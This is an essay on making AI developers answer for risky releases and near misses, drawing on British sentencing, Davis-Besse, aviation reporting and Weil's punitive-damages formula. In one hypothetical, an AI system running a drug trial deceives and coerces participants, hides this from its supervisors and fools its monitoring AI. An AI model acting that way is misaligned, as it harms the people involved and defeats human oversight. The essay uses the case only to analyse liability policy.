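A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime. In England, prosecutors need only show that a driver had more than the legal limit of alcohol in her body, so Lara is as guilty of drink-driving as Ursula. Because the limit is fixed, courts don't have to estimate how likely each driver was to hit someone. Ursula also faces a much more serious charge because she killed a child. The maximum sentence for drink-driving is six months in prison, while a drunk driver who kills someone by driving carelessly can go to prison for life.

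Many American states have a more general offence of reckless endangerment, which section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code defines. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* covers reckless conduct that "places or may place" someone in danger of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* covers reckless conduct that creates a substantial risk of serious injury. Beth would probably be guilty in either state for pulling the trigger behind Adam, even though the chamber was empty. A prosecutor could in principle charge A's executives too, but would have to prove that they knew about the risk and had no good reason to take it. Both states class these offences as misdemeanours, the less serious kind of crime.

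Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is stricter with employers. They must, so far as is reasonably practicable, avoid exposing the public to risks from their work, and prosecutors do not have to prove recklessness. In 1993 the Court of Appeal heard a case about the Science Museum in London, where inspectors had found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the cooling towers. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that prosecutors had not shown any actual risk to the public. The judges upheld the conviction, reasoning that in ordinary English a risk is a possibility of danger. Lord Justice Steyn thought the museum's narrower reading would make the Act much harder to enforce.

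Courts do not punish every conceivable danger under the Act. In 2008 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster whose three-year-old pupil had jumped from playground steps, hurt his head and later died. The judges said that a risk had to be real and not merely fanciful. In the same year the House of Lords described the relevant risk as one that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, according to *R v Chargot*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS. Once prosecutors have shown such a risk, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. That puts the burden of proof on whoever knows most about the danger, much as Häggström wants for AI developers.

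### How British judges put a price on risk

In England and Wales, judges who fine a company for exposing people to danger follow a guideline that starts with how blameworthy the company was. Culpability is very high if the company deliberately broke the law or flagrantly disregarded it. It is high if, for example, the company ignored its employees' concerns or changed nothing after an earlier incident had exposed the danger. It is low if the company made serious efforts that fell short on one occasion.

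The judge then considers how bad the harm could have been and how likely it was. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, this step depends on the risk of harm rather than the harm that occurred. These two assessments put the offence in one of four categories. For a company with a turnover of at least £50 million and very high culpability, the fines are as follows.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
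|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example of the risk | High likelihood of death | Medium likelihood of death | Low likelihood of death | Low likelihood of a lasting but less severe injury |
| Starting point | £4 million | £2 million | £1 million | £500,000 |
| Range | £2.6–10 million | £1–5.25 million | £500,000–2.7 million | £240,000–1.3 million |

The fine also depends on the size of the company. For the offence that costs a large company £4 million, the fine for a business with a turnover below £2 million would start at £250,000, according to the British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences*. Individuals can go to prison, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *New sentencing guidelines for health and safety offences* gives a starting point of 18 months for the most serious offence.

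Actual harm still raises the fine. If the offence was a significant cause of harm, or put many people in danger, the judge must consider moving it to a higher category or substantially raising the fine within the same category's range.

Suppose a judge applied this row to the three developers. A 2 per cent chance of deaths would probably count as low, so A's fine would start at £1 million, or £2 million if the judge raised it because A had endangered so many patients. B's fine would start at the same level, but the deaths would be a further reason to increase it. C's 40 per cent chance would surely count as at least medium, so its fine would start at £2 million or more, before any increase for the number of people it endangered. C could easily pay more than B, despite having hurt nobody. This is close to what the risk-based view recommends, though B would pay extra for its bad luck.

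Judges also have to decide what "likely" means when a small risk falls on many people. Faltec, a manufacturer near Newcastle, pleaded guilty after outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease in 2014 and 2015. 2 Hare Court (2019), a London barristers' chambers, reports that the Crown Court put the company's culpability at the top end of medium. The dangers were well known, and nobody at the company had the training to supervise its contractors properly. Crimeline's *Faltec Europe Ltd v Health and Safety Executive [2019] EWCA Crim 520* gives statistical evidence that up to 4 in 10,000 people exposed to an outbreak from a cooling tower would be expected to die. The risk to any one neighbour is small, but up to four people would be expected to die if 10,000 were exposed.

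The guideline would be of little use against a catastrophe. Its highest level of harm includes the death of one person, so a judge would use the same starting point for a risk to one worker as for a risk to ten million people. Even a £10 million fine would be only 0.05 per cent of turnover for a developer that took in £20 billion a year. Judges could already go above the range for very large companies, and the guideline changed in June 2025 to cover such companies more clearly. A lawyer quoted in the British Safety Council's *Updated sentencing guidelines could see fines ‘significantly increase’* thinks starting points could rise significantly, while Mondaq's *Very large organisations sentencing guidelines* argues that the changes mostly write down what judges were already doing.

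### A hole in a reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor's lid when the nozzle tipped sideways, though solid steel should have held it upright. They cleared away a crust of boric acid, which the plant adds to its cooling water, and found a hole the size of a pineapple. Leaking acid had eaten through the six-inch-thick lid to a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick. Only that lining held back water at about 2,000 pounds per square inch, which it was not designed to do. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's investigators, notes that the lining had started to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

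If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. Emergency pumps would have replaced it, first with water from a tank and later with spilled water recycled from a sump at the bottom of the building. But loose paint and insulation could have blocked the sump. GAO concluded that if the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted and released radioactive material into the environment.

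The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated how likely this had been in the year before workers found the hole. It put the chance of a large leak at 3 per cent, compared with about 5 in a million at a normal plant. If there was a large leak, the sump had a 20 per cent chance of failing, and there was an 80 per cent chance that operators could not recover from that failure. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.48 per cent, and other sequences of events raised the total risk of core damage to about 0.6 per cent. With different assumptions about the sump, the total rose to several per cent.

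Davis-Besse came close to a meltdown, but less certainly to a public disaster. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The analysts' estimate of 6 in 1,000 is higher than the company's evidence supported before March 2002, because the analysts knew about the hole. A fair judgment of the company depends on what it knew or should have known when it kept the plant running.

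FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had plenty of warning. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) lists boric acid clogging the plant's filters, collecting on its air coolers and building up on the reactor lid. In May 2000 FirstEnergy restarted the reactor without finishing the required cleaning and inspection. In August 2001 the NRC told plants of this kind to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a planned refuelling shutdown, and sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections had been good enough.

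The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but accepted a compromise that let the reactor run until mid-February. GAO thought this decision lacked credibility. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, yet still above the level the agency normally accepted. Its inspectors had seen signs of the leaks without recognising their importance, and the agency had rated the operator a good performer throughout the years when the lid was probably corroding.

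In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, then the largest in its history. According to the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005), $5 million of this was for restarting and running the reactor without dealing with the leak. The remaining $450,000 was for other violations, including giving the NRC inaccurate information. The NRC also banned several people from the industry for five years.

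Prosecutors focused more on the lies. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, which postponed criminal charges while the company kept to certain terms. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. About $4.3 million of the money went to community projects. Juries convicted two former employees of making false statements or concealing facts, and acquitted a contractor. The two employees received probation and fines of $7,500 and $4,500.

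Some critics thought the penalty was too light. The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* compares the settlement with FirstEnergy's annual income of $878 million and quotes the congressman Dennis Kucinich calling it "a slap on the wrist". The company could not recover the money from its customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). But ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine* puts the cost of the two-year repair shutdown at $600 million, so the $5.45 million fine and the $28 million settlement together made up about 5 per cent of the episode's total cost.

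The Justice Department said the penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had earned by misleading the NRC. The penalty was probably too small to deter another company. If a lie earns $28 million and a company has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, a $28 million penalty leaves it $14 million ahead on average.

The industry did learn from Davis-Besse. The NRC ordered closer inspections at similar plants, and during one of these in 2010, staff found cracks in the nozzles of Davis-Besse's replacement lid, this time before leaking acid had weakened the lid. Punishing the company does not seem to have prevented this learning. But prosecutors had punished it mainly for deceiving the NRC, and a penalty for deception gives companies less reason to hide problems.

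### The cost of silence

The main objection to punishing near misses is that people will hide them. An accident that kills patients is hard to conceal, but A may be the only company that knows how close the gang came to stopping the ventilators. If A expects a fine, it can record the event as a brief network fault. Its engineers can also keep near misses off the record without lying, by no longer looking closely at odd log entries or by discussing them only by telephone.

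Keeping quiet about a near miss can lead to deaths. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what their clearance allowed and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

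Fines could therefore make an industry more dangerous even if they make each company more careful. Suppose a group of developers has 100 near misses a year and reports 60 of them. A regulator starts fining developers for near misses, so they take more care and the number falls to 80. But if they now report only a fifth of them, everyone else learns from just 16 a year. The fines have prevented 20 near misses, but they have also eliminated 44 reports, any one of which could have been as valuable as United's.

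Prosecuting people for a near miss may have discouraged incident reporting in the Netherlands. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon a take-off in poor visibility because a truck was towing a jumbo jet across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged several air traffic controllers. Sidney Dekker, an accident researcher, writes that Dutch controllers filed half as many incident reports afterwards.

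### The pilots' bargain

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known attempt to solve this problem. After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their mistakes. Few pilots trusted an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which does not license or discipline pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details from each report, look for patterns and warn the industry.

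Pilots get limited immunity in return for reporting their mistakes. If a pilot strays into the wrong airspace, she can send NASA a report within ten days, and the FAA may not use the report against her. If the FAA learns about the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. To avoid these penalties, she must have broken the rule by accident, and the FAA must not have found her guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

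The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, or cases that show a pilot is unqualified or incompetent. It also does not cover accidents, so two pilots who make the same mistake can be treated differently because only one of them crashes. There is a practical reason for this difference, although it looks like moral luck. The government offers immunity for near misses because a pilot's report may be the only evidence that anything happened. It does not need to offer her anything for information about a crash, since investigators will arrive whether or not she reports it.

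### Does protection work?

There is good evidence that protection increases reporting. Pilots have sent NASA more than two million reports. A 2001 Danish law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment. Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. The risk of a near miss cannot have risen 65-fold in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from events that controllers would not have reported previously.

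It is much harder to show that the extra reports make flying safer. American airlines have far fewer fatal accidents per flight than they did in 1976, but they also have better engines, simulators and instruments that warn pilots about nearby mountains. Nobody has run an experiment in which only half of airlines protect people who report mistakes. Some reports may also add little, because pilots have a reason to report any violation that the FAA might discover anyway. The TWA crash suggests how reports could save lives, but we can't tell from it how many lives they have saved.

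A written promise of fair treatment may not be enough to make people feel safe reporting errors. Many American hospitals have adopted policies that make this promise, but Marc Edwards, a doctor who studied the policies, found in 2018 that staff still often feared blame. A nurse who has watched a colleague lose her job after reporting a mistake is unlikely to trust a new policy.

### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

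Safety researchers call the idea behind many of these schemes "just culture". The psychologist James Reason described it in the 1990s as an atmosphere of trust in which people can report mistakes but know which conduct is unacceptable. European aviation law protects front-line staff whose decisions fit their training and experience, but not those who commit gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts.

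The engineer and lawyer David Marx divides conduct into three kinds in his account of "just culture". A nurse who picks up the wrong one of two similar bottles has made a human error, and her manager should console her and redesign the labels. A nurse who has stopped checking labels because nobody else on her ward does has picked up a bad habit, and her manager should coach her. A nurse who knows that the bottle may be the wrong one and uses it anyway is reckless, and punishment may be right. Marx would give the same response whether or not the patient was harmed, so just culture is a form of risk-based judgement.

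James Reason recommends asking whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If they would have, punishing one of them is unlikely to make the rest safer. This test works well for an engineer who misreads a confusing control panel, but less well for a company's executives, since executives at every AI company might release a dangerous model under enough pressure from competitors. The court in the tugboat case held that a common practice can still be careless.

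Dekker also points out that somebody has to decide where honest error ends and recklessness begins. Davis-Besse shows how hard this can be. A jury convicted David Geisen, a manager at the plant, of concealing facts and making false statements. But a licensing board cancelled his five-year ban from the industry because it was not persuaded that he had known the information was false, even though it had to find this only more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. If two panels can disagree after years of investigation, an engineer cannot be sure beforehand that a panel will call her mistake honest.

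### Which near misses deserve a penalty

A workable rule has to weigh the near misses a penalty would prevent against those it would lead companies to hide. Punishing honest mistakes prevents very little, because nobody chooses to make them, and it can lead companies to hide a great deal. Punishing recklessness prevents more, because people can choose not to take the risk. It may also lead to less concealment, because a company that ignores its testers' warnings is already unlikely to volunteer a full account of its near misses.

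The penalty should be for the dangerous release, not the near miss. If A released its model recklessly, it deserves the same fine whether the gang came within forty seconds of stopping the ventilators or never tried the model at all. The near miss is only a reason to investigate. Penalizing the release also gives careful developers less reason to hide near misses, since they have little to fear from an investigation.

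These principles suggest the following rule for A's near miss at the hospital.

| What A did | If A promptly reports the near miss | If A hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Took proper care, but the gang exploited a fault that nobody could have foreseen | Learning only | Penalty for hiding it |
| Carelessly left out a test that a reasonable developer would have run | Public criticism and a deadline for repairs | Fine for the carelessness and for hiding it |
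| Had a similar near miss before and left the cause unrepaired | Reduced fine | Full fine and a penalty for hiding it |
| Knowingly took a substantial and unjustified risk | Reduced fine, and possible charges against executives | Full fine, a penalty for hiding it, and possible charges against executives |

Under this rule, the cracks that Davis-Besse's staff found in 2010 should have been treated only as something to learn from. Missing the significance of the clogged filters deserved at least blame. Restarting the reactor without the required inspection and misleading the NRC both deserved penalties.

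Careless developers that report promptly would avoid a fine the first time. The regulator would give up a chance to fine a negligent company before any harm occurs, but a careless developer often does not know what it has overlooked, and it can learn as much from an honest report as from a fine. If it then fails to repair the fault, it can no longer claim ignorance. British judges already follow part of this approach, treating a failure to act on earlier incidents as a sign of high culpability and reducing fines for companies that report themselves.

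The penalty for hiding a near miss has to be large enough that reporting it costs the developer less, so a regulator that is better at finding near misses can set lower penalties. Suppose a reckless developer would pay £5 million if it reported a near miss, and has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught if it does not. Staying silent saves it money on average unless the total penalty for getting caught is more than £25 million. If protection for whistle-blowers and better access for outside evaluators raised the chance of getting caught to 50 per cent, a penalty of just over £10 million would be enough.

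Employees need more protection than their employers. An engineer who reports that she misconfigured a safeguard should be treated like a pilot who reports entering the wrong airspace. Her report should not become evidence against her, and her company should not be able to fire her for sending it. The company does not need the same immunity, because it chose how much to spend on safety and when to release the model. Regulators could still use its test results and internal messages against it.

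### How AI developers differ from pilots

Learning from near misses without punishing anyone suits an engineer's slip much better than an executive's decision to ignore an engineer's warning. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of punishment, because a dangerous mistake may kill them. A risky release usually puts AI executives in no more danger than anyone else, and they profit if it goes well. Most pilot errors also happen in seconds, while executives can spend weeks deciding whether to release a model.

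Pilots' near misses are also easier for others to detect. Controllers, radar and flight recorders may all reveal that two aircraft came too close, but the only record of a near miss at an AI company may be in its own logs. Kierans and colleagues add that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, where outside regulators cannot see them. Some AI statutes now require developers to report certain incidents, but a developer can break that duty without penalty if nobody else knows about the incident.

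Reports about AI may be harder to share than aviation reports. The TWA crew could have used United's warning without endangering anyone, but a detailed description of how a gang got round A's safeguards could help other gangs do the same, and could also reveal trade secrets. AI developers would therefore need a body like NASA, with no power to punish them and enough expertise to decide what to publish and what to send privately to other companies. The lessons may also go out of date sooner, since developers replace their models far more often than airlines replace their aircraft.

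The nuclear industry has a different arrangement, which may suit a small number of large companies better. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another and share what they learn. The Institute normally keeps its findings within the industry. But when one company failed to act on its warnings, the Institute took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI version could start with private advice and go to a regulator only if a developer ignored it. Its members would have to be willing to report a competitor, and outsiders would have to check that members were not protecting one another.

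Trout also proposes strict liability for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", which would include events that could easily have caused catastrophic losses. If a gang used A's model to do $50,000 of damage to a hospital's network and nearly stopped its ventilators, A would have to pay for the damage even if it had been careful. A would have less reason to hide the event than if it faced a fine based on the patients who might have died, because it would pay only for the harm that occurred.

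Immunity from fines also leaves a company with other reasons to stay silent. A pilot hides a mistake mainly because she fears for her licence, so the FAA can remove much of her motive by promising not to suspend it. FirstEnergy misled the NRC because it wanted to keep its reactor running until the planned shutdown, and immunity would not have changed that motive. An AI developer that reports a serious near miss may have to delay a release while its rivals catch up. The regulator cannot promise to prevent that delay, because safety may require it.

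## Can the law make a developer answer for a catastrophe that has not happened?

A regulator can fine a developer for a reckless release only if a law authorizes it. In most American cases about dangerous products, courts act only after someone is hurt and sues, and a successful plaintiff recovers what they lost. Lawmakers who want developers to answer for catastrophes that never happened can keep relying on these lawsuits but make developers pay for more than the harm they caused, or they can allow pre-harm enforcement, which is legal action against unsafe conduct before it hurts anyone.

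### Damages for what might have happened

The law professor Gabriel Weil has developed the most detailed approach based on lawsuits. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for developers, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss).

American law already applies strict liability to people who blast rock with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts to treat developing the most powerful AI systems the same way. He thinks the questions in ordinary negligence cases are too narrow. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether B had run the usual tests, but not whether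 anyone should have released such a model.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan replies that courts can already find it negligent to do something that is too dangerous to do at all. A Pennsylvania court has said this about selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a British judge said it in 1951 about playing cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan seems to be right about what the law allows, but a patient who sued B for negligence would have to prove that the release was unreasonable, which strict liability would not require.

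Developers would also have to buy insurance, with more coverage required for potentially more dangerous models. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects insurers to be more cautious than developers. A company that could not find an insurer, or raise enough capital to cover itself, could not release its model. Insurance also makes what a developer pays depend on risk rather than luck. If an attack on hospitals would cost $10 billion, an insurer that accepted the estimates for the three developers would charge A and B at least $200 million each and C at least $4 billion, before anyone knew how their releases would turn out.

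In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that current insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, roughly the value of 1,000 lives. For risks beyond that, he would have courts wait until a developer causes a smaller harm that shows how much worse things could have been, and then make the developer pay for the larger risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, hides this from its supervisors, and fools the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million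 in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil thinks the developer was lucky that the system's dangerous behaviour came to light through such a small harm.

### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected from the release, given what the developer knew or should have known at the time.
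- CP is the plaintiff's own damages.
- CT is the total harm to expect from the release that is small enough for the developer to pay for.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury goes with the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the payable harms.

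In the drug trial, N is $2 billion, CP is $100,000 and CT is $10 million. If every injury is an equally good sign of the larger danger, EP/EA is 1 and each share is $20 million. A participant whose injury came from an ordinary dosing error would get much less, because preventing dosing errors would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

But $20 million each is enough only if the developer was certain to face these claims. Suppose that, at release, there was a one in ten chance that the system's deceit would injure people who could prove it. The developer would then expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for imposing a $2 billion risk. The formula corrects for this if CT means the harm expected at the time of release, which is $1 million instead of $10 million. Each participant's share then rises to $200 million. Weil's definition of CT supports this reading, but he also writes that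 estimating CT really means finding out how much harm the system has done. A jury that followed that advice would set the award at a tenth of what it should be.

### Awards that nobody could collect

Suppose a release carries a one in a billion chance of human extinction, again valued at $80 quadrillion. The expected harm is $80 million. If only one such release in ten leads to a successful claim, the award has to be $800 million to make up for the nine that don't. A large developer could pay that, and the prospect of having to would give it a reason to spend up to $80 million on removing the risk.

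The award rises to $800 billion if the chance of extinction is one in a million. Even a company worth $1 trillion could hardly pay it, because most of its value comes from investors' hopes for future profits, and the judgment would end those hopes. The defendant would again be judgment-proof, which is the problem Weil introduced punitive damages to solve.

The limit remains even if warnings are more common. A developer certain to face a successful claim would owe the full expected harm. If it had $1 trillion to lose, it could pay for a chance of extinction no higher than 1 in 80,000. At a 2 per cent chance it would owe $1.6 quadrillion, or 1,600 times everything it had. The threat of losing the whole company over a $10 million injury would still be a stronger deterrent than existing law provides. But the company would lose the same amount whether the risk was 1 in 80,000 or 1 in 50, so the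 threat would give it no reason to prefer the smaller risk. The scheme is better suited to smaller disasters. For a pandemic that would do $100 trillion of harm, the same company could pay for a risk of up to 1 per cent.

Weil acknowledges that punitive damages depend on warning shots to work. If there are 1,000 warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, he writes, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. With only ten, punitive damages probably cannot make developers guard against the most extreme risks. If warning shots were rare, he would consider having an agency approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

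### Would the Constitution allow it?

American courts normally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil accepts that plaintiffs could rarely prove either in AI cases and wants state courts or legislatures to drop the requirement. A developer that released a model despite warnings from its own testers might already be liable for punitive damages.

The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is a harder problem. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down an award of $145 million in punitive damages to a couple whose compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. In the drug trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. In 2007 the Court held that a jury may consider the risk to people outside the case when it decides how badly a company behaved, but may not use punitive damages to punish the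 company for injuring them. Nearly all the victims of a future pandemic would be outside the case.

Weil notes that some precedents support punitive damages many times larger than compensation. The most helpful is probably a 1993 case over oil and gas rights, in which the Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. Several justices considered how much the defendant's scheme would have cost its victim if it had worked, which is much the same as Weil's reasoning. A statute cannot override the Constitution, but it could make the Court more likely to uphold such awards, because the Court also considers whether defendants had fair notice of the penalty. Weil prefers legislation anyway, because developers change their decisions when they expect to pay, and a court cannot announce its rule before the first case.

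### Jurors' guesses

A jury that has never seen an AI safety test would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil suggests calculating N, the expected harm, by adding up the expected harm from particular kinds of disaster. For each one, experts would estimate the probability that the system was capable of contributing to it, the probability that the disaster would happen if it was, and the resulting harm. A 20 per cent chance that the system could help make a pandemic pathogen, a one in 1,000 chance of someone using that help successfully, and a $10 trillion loss would add $2 billion to N. The total is a minimum, since nobody can list every possible disaster.

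Weil thinks regulators face this difficulty too, because an official who writes a safety rule must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly. The official has to do so earlier and with less evidence than a court would, since no system has failed yet. In the AXRP interview, Weil adds that individual juries can be wildly wrong without distorting developers' incentives, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction.

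That condition probably does not hold. Kamin and Rachlinski's mock jurors were more than twice as likely to think a precaution necessary after a flood as before one, and jurors under Weil's proposal would always be judging after an injury. Weil would tell them to estimate the risk as it stood at the time of the release, but a similar instruction did not help Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors. He would also let the failure count as evidence of what the developer should have known. That is fair in principle but difficult to separate from hindsight.

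Errors that cancel out on average can also weaken the incentive when awards are very large. Suppose the right award is $10 billion and the developer has exactly that much. If half of all juries award nothing and half award $20 billion, the average award is correct, but the developer can pay only $10 billion of the larger award, so it pays $5 billion on average. Accuracy therefore matters most for the large risks that the scheme is meant to deter.

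### Removing the warnings

A developer facing damages like these might try to prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits and leave the large danger alone. It could, for example, train its models not to deceive people over minor matters where the models would get caught. The formula is meant to make this pointless. If the developer halves the expected payable harm, CT, it faces half as many claims, but the punitive damages for each one double. Its expected punitive damages fall only if it reduces N, the uninsurable harm itself, or eliminates the payable harms completely.

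However, this too works only while the developer can pay. Suppose N is $2 billion, there is a 10 per cent chance of a successful claim, and the developer has $20 billion. The award is $20 billion, and the expected payment is $2 billion, as it should be. If the developer cuts the chance of a successful claim to 1 per cent by hiding the warnings, without making the model any safer, the award should rise to $200 billion. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so its expected payment falls to $200 million, which is $1.8 billion less than before.

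*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds two practical objections. Injuries that reliably accompany an uninsurable risk may be hard to find. A punitive award is also a very indirect signal about what to fix, so a developer may think its money is better spent on lawyers than on safety work.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout would have the government charge developers for the risk before anything goes wrong. Each time a developer trained a model above a certain size, it would pay a fee based on the probability and cost of various disasters. In return, the state would take on the liability for those disasters. Governments already do something like this for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Trout concedes that a government could not pay after human extinction either, but that matters less for his scheme than for Weil's, because the developer would already have paid. He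 also calls the fee a tax on risk, which seems more accurate than "insurance" in the case of extinction.

To set the fee, officials would survey experts, including the developers, about how likely particular disasters are. Trout wants to reward honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn money if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 per cent answer "one in 1,000" when the group expected only 15 per cent to, everyone who gave that answer earns money. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so experts can expect the group to underestimate how many share their real opinion, and they should earn more by answering honestly.

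Developers would still be tempted to give low estimates to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and fining anyone who colludes. The government would spend part of the money on safety research, matching developers' contributions under a rule that favours projects with many backers. If four companies each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million in total, while a project that got $4 million from one company would get nothing extra.

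Of these schemes, Trout's comes closest to charging for risk alone. If the survey could distinguish between their releases, A and B would pay the same fee and C would pay far more, whatever happened afterwards. But Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, even though he criticises the old nuclear fees for depending only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. Unless the survey also covered each company's precautions, a careless developer would pay as much as a careful one with a model of the same size. Weil has a related doubt about taxing AI risk. It is hard to say how much danger a particular decision at an AI company adds, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it.

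The sums are also extreme. At a one in a billion chance of extinction, the fee would be $80 million per training run, which the largest companies could afford. At one in a million it would be $80 billion, and hardly anyone would train a model. A ban might be the right policy at that level of risk, but then the industry's existence would depend on the survey, and experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of 1,000.

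For disasters that insurers could cover, Trout prefers a scheme closer to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the Act as having three layers. Insurers cover the first $500 million or so, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Trout would likewise make AI developers strictly liable up to a cap and require them to carry insurance. He would set the cap well above what they could pay by themselves, but he thinks a cap much higher than $200 billion would just make companies do less, without making them more careful. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe and officials can tell operators to do it, whereas nobody knows how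 to do the same for AI systems of any ability, so developers should have to worry about losses above the cap.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

Economists compared lawsuits with safety regulation long before there were AI companies to argue about. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations:

- whether private parties or officials know more about the risk
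- whether the injurer could pay for the harm
- whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

Lawsuits usually have an advantage over regulation in knowledge and cost, because companies tend to understand their own activities and courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it caused, or when victims could not trace the harm to the company.

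The strongest reason to regulate AI developers is that they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe they cause. Ramakrishnan hopes that negligence law can reduce this problem, since a careful company escapes liability. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three sets of safeguards. The last two columns of this table add the cost of the safeguards to the expected loss, first for society and then for the company under strict liability.

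| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for society | Total for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2 per cent | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 per cent | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 per cent | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 per cent | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic safeguards, although society does best with the comprehensive ones. Under negligence law, if a court would excuse any developer with advanced safeguards, the company saves money by installing them, because it then pays $50 million and owes no damages. But if the court insisted on comprehensive safeguards, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected total of $60 million, so it would choose the basic ones instead. On Ramakrishnan's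 figures, negligence law achieves more than strict liability but still does not get the company to install the comprehensive safeguards. A regulator could do that by refusing to let the company release the model until they were in place.

Victims may also be unable to trace the harm to a developer. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, investigators might never find out which model it was, or even that a model was involved. The cost of regulation is a weaker objection than usual, because officials would have to inspect perhaps a dozen companies rather than, say, millions of drivers.

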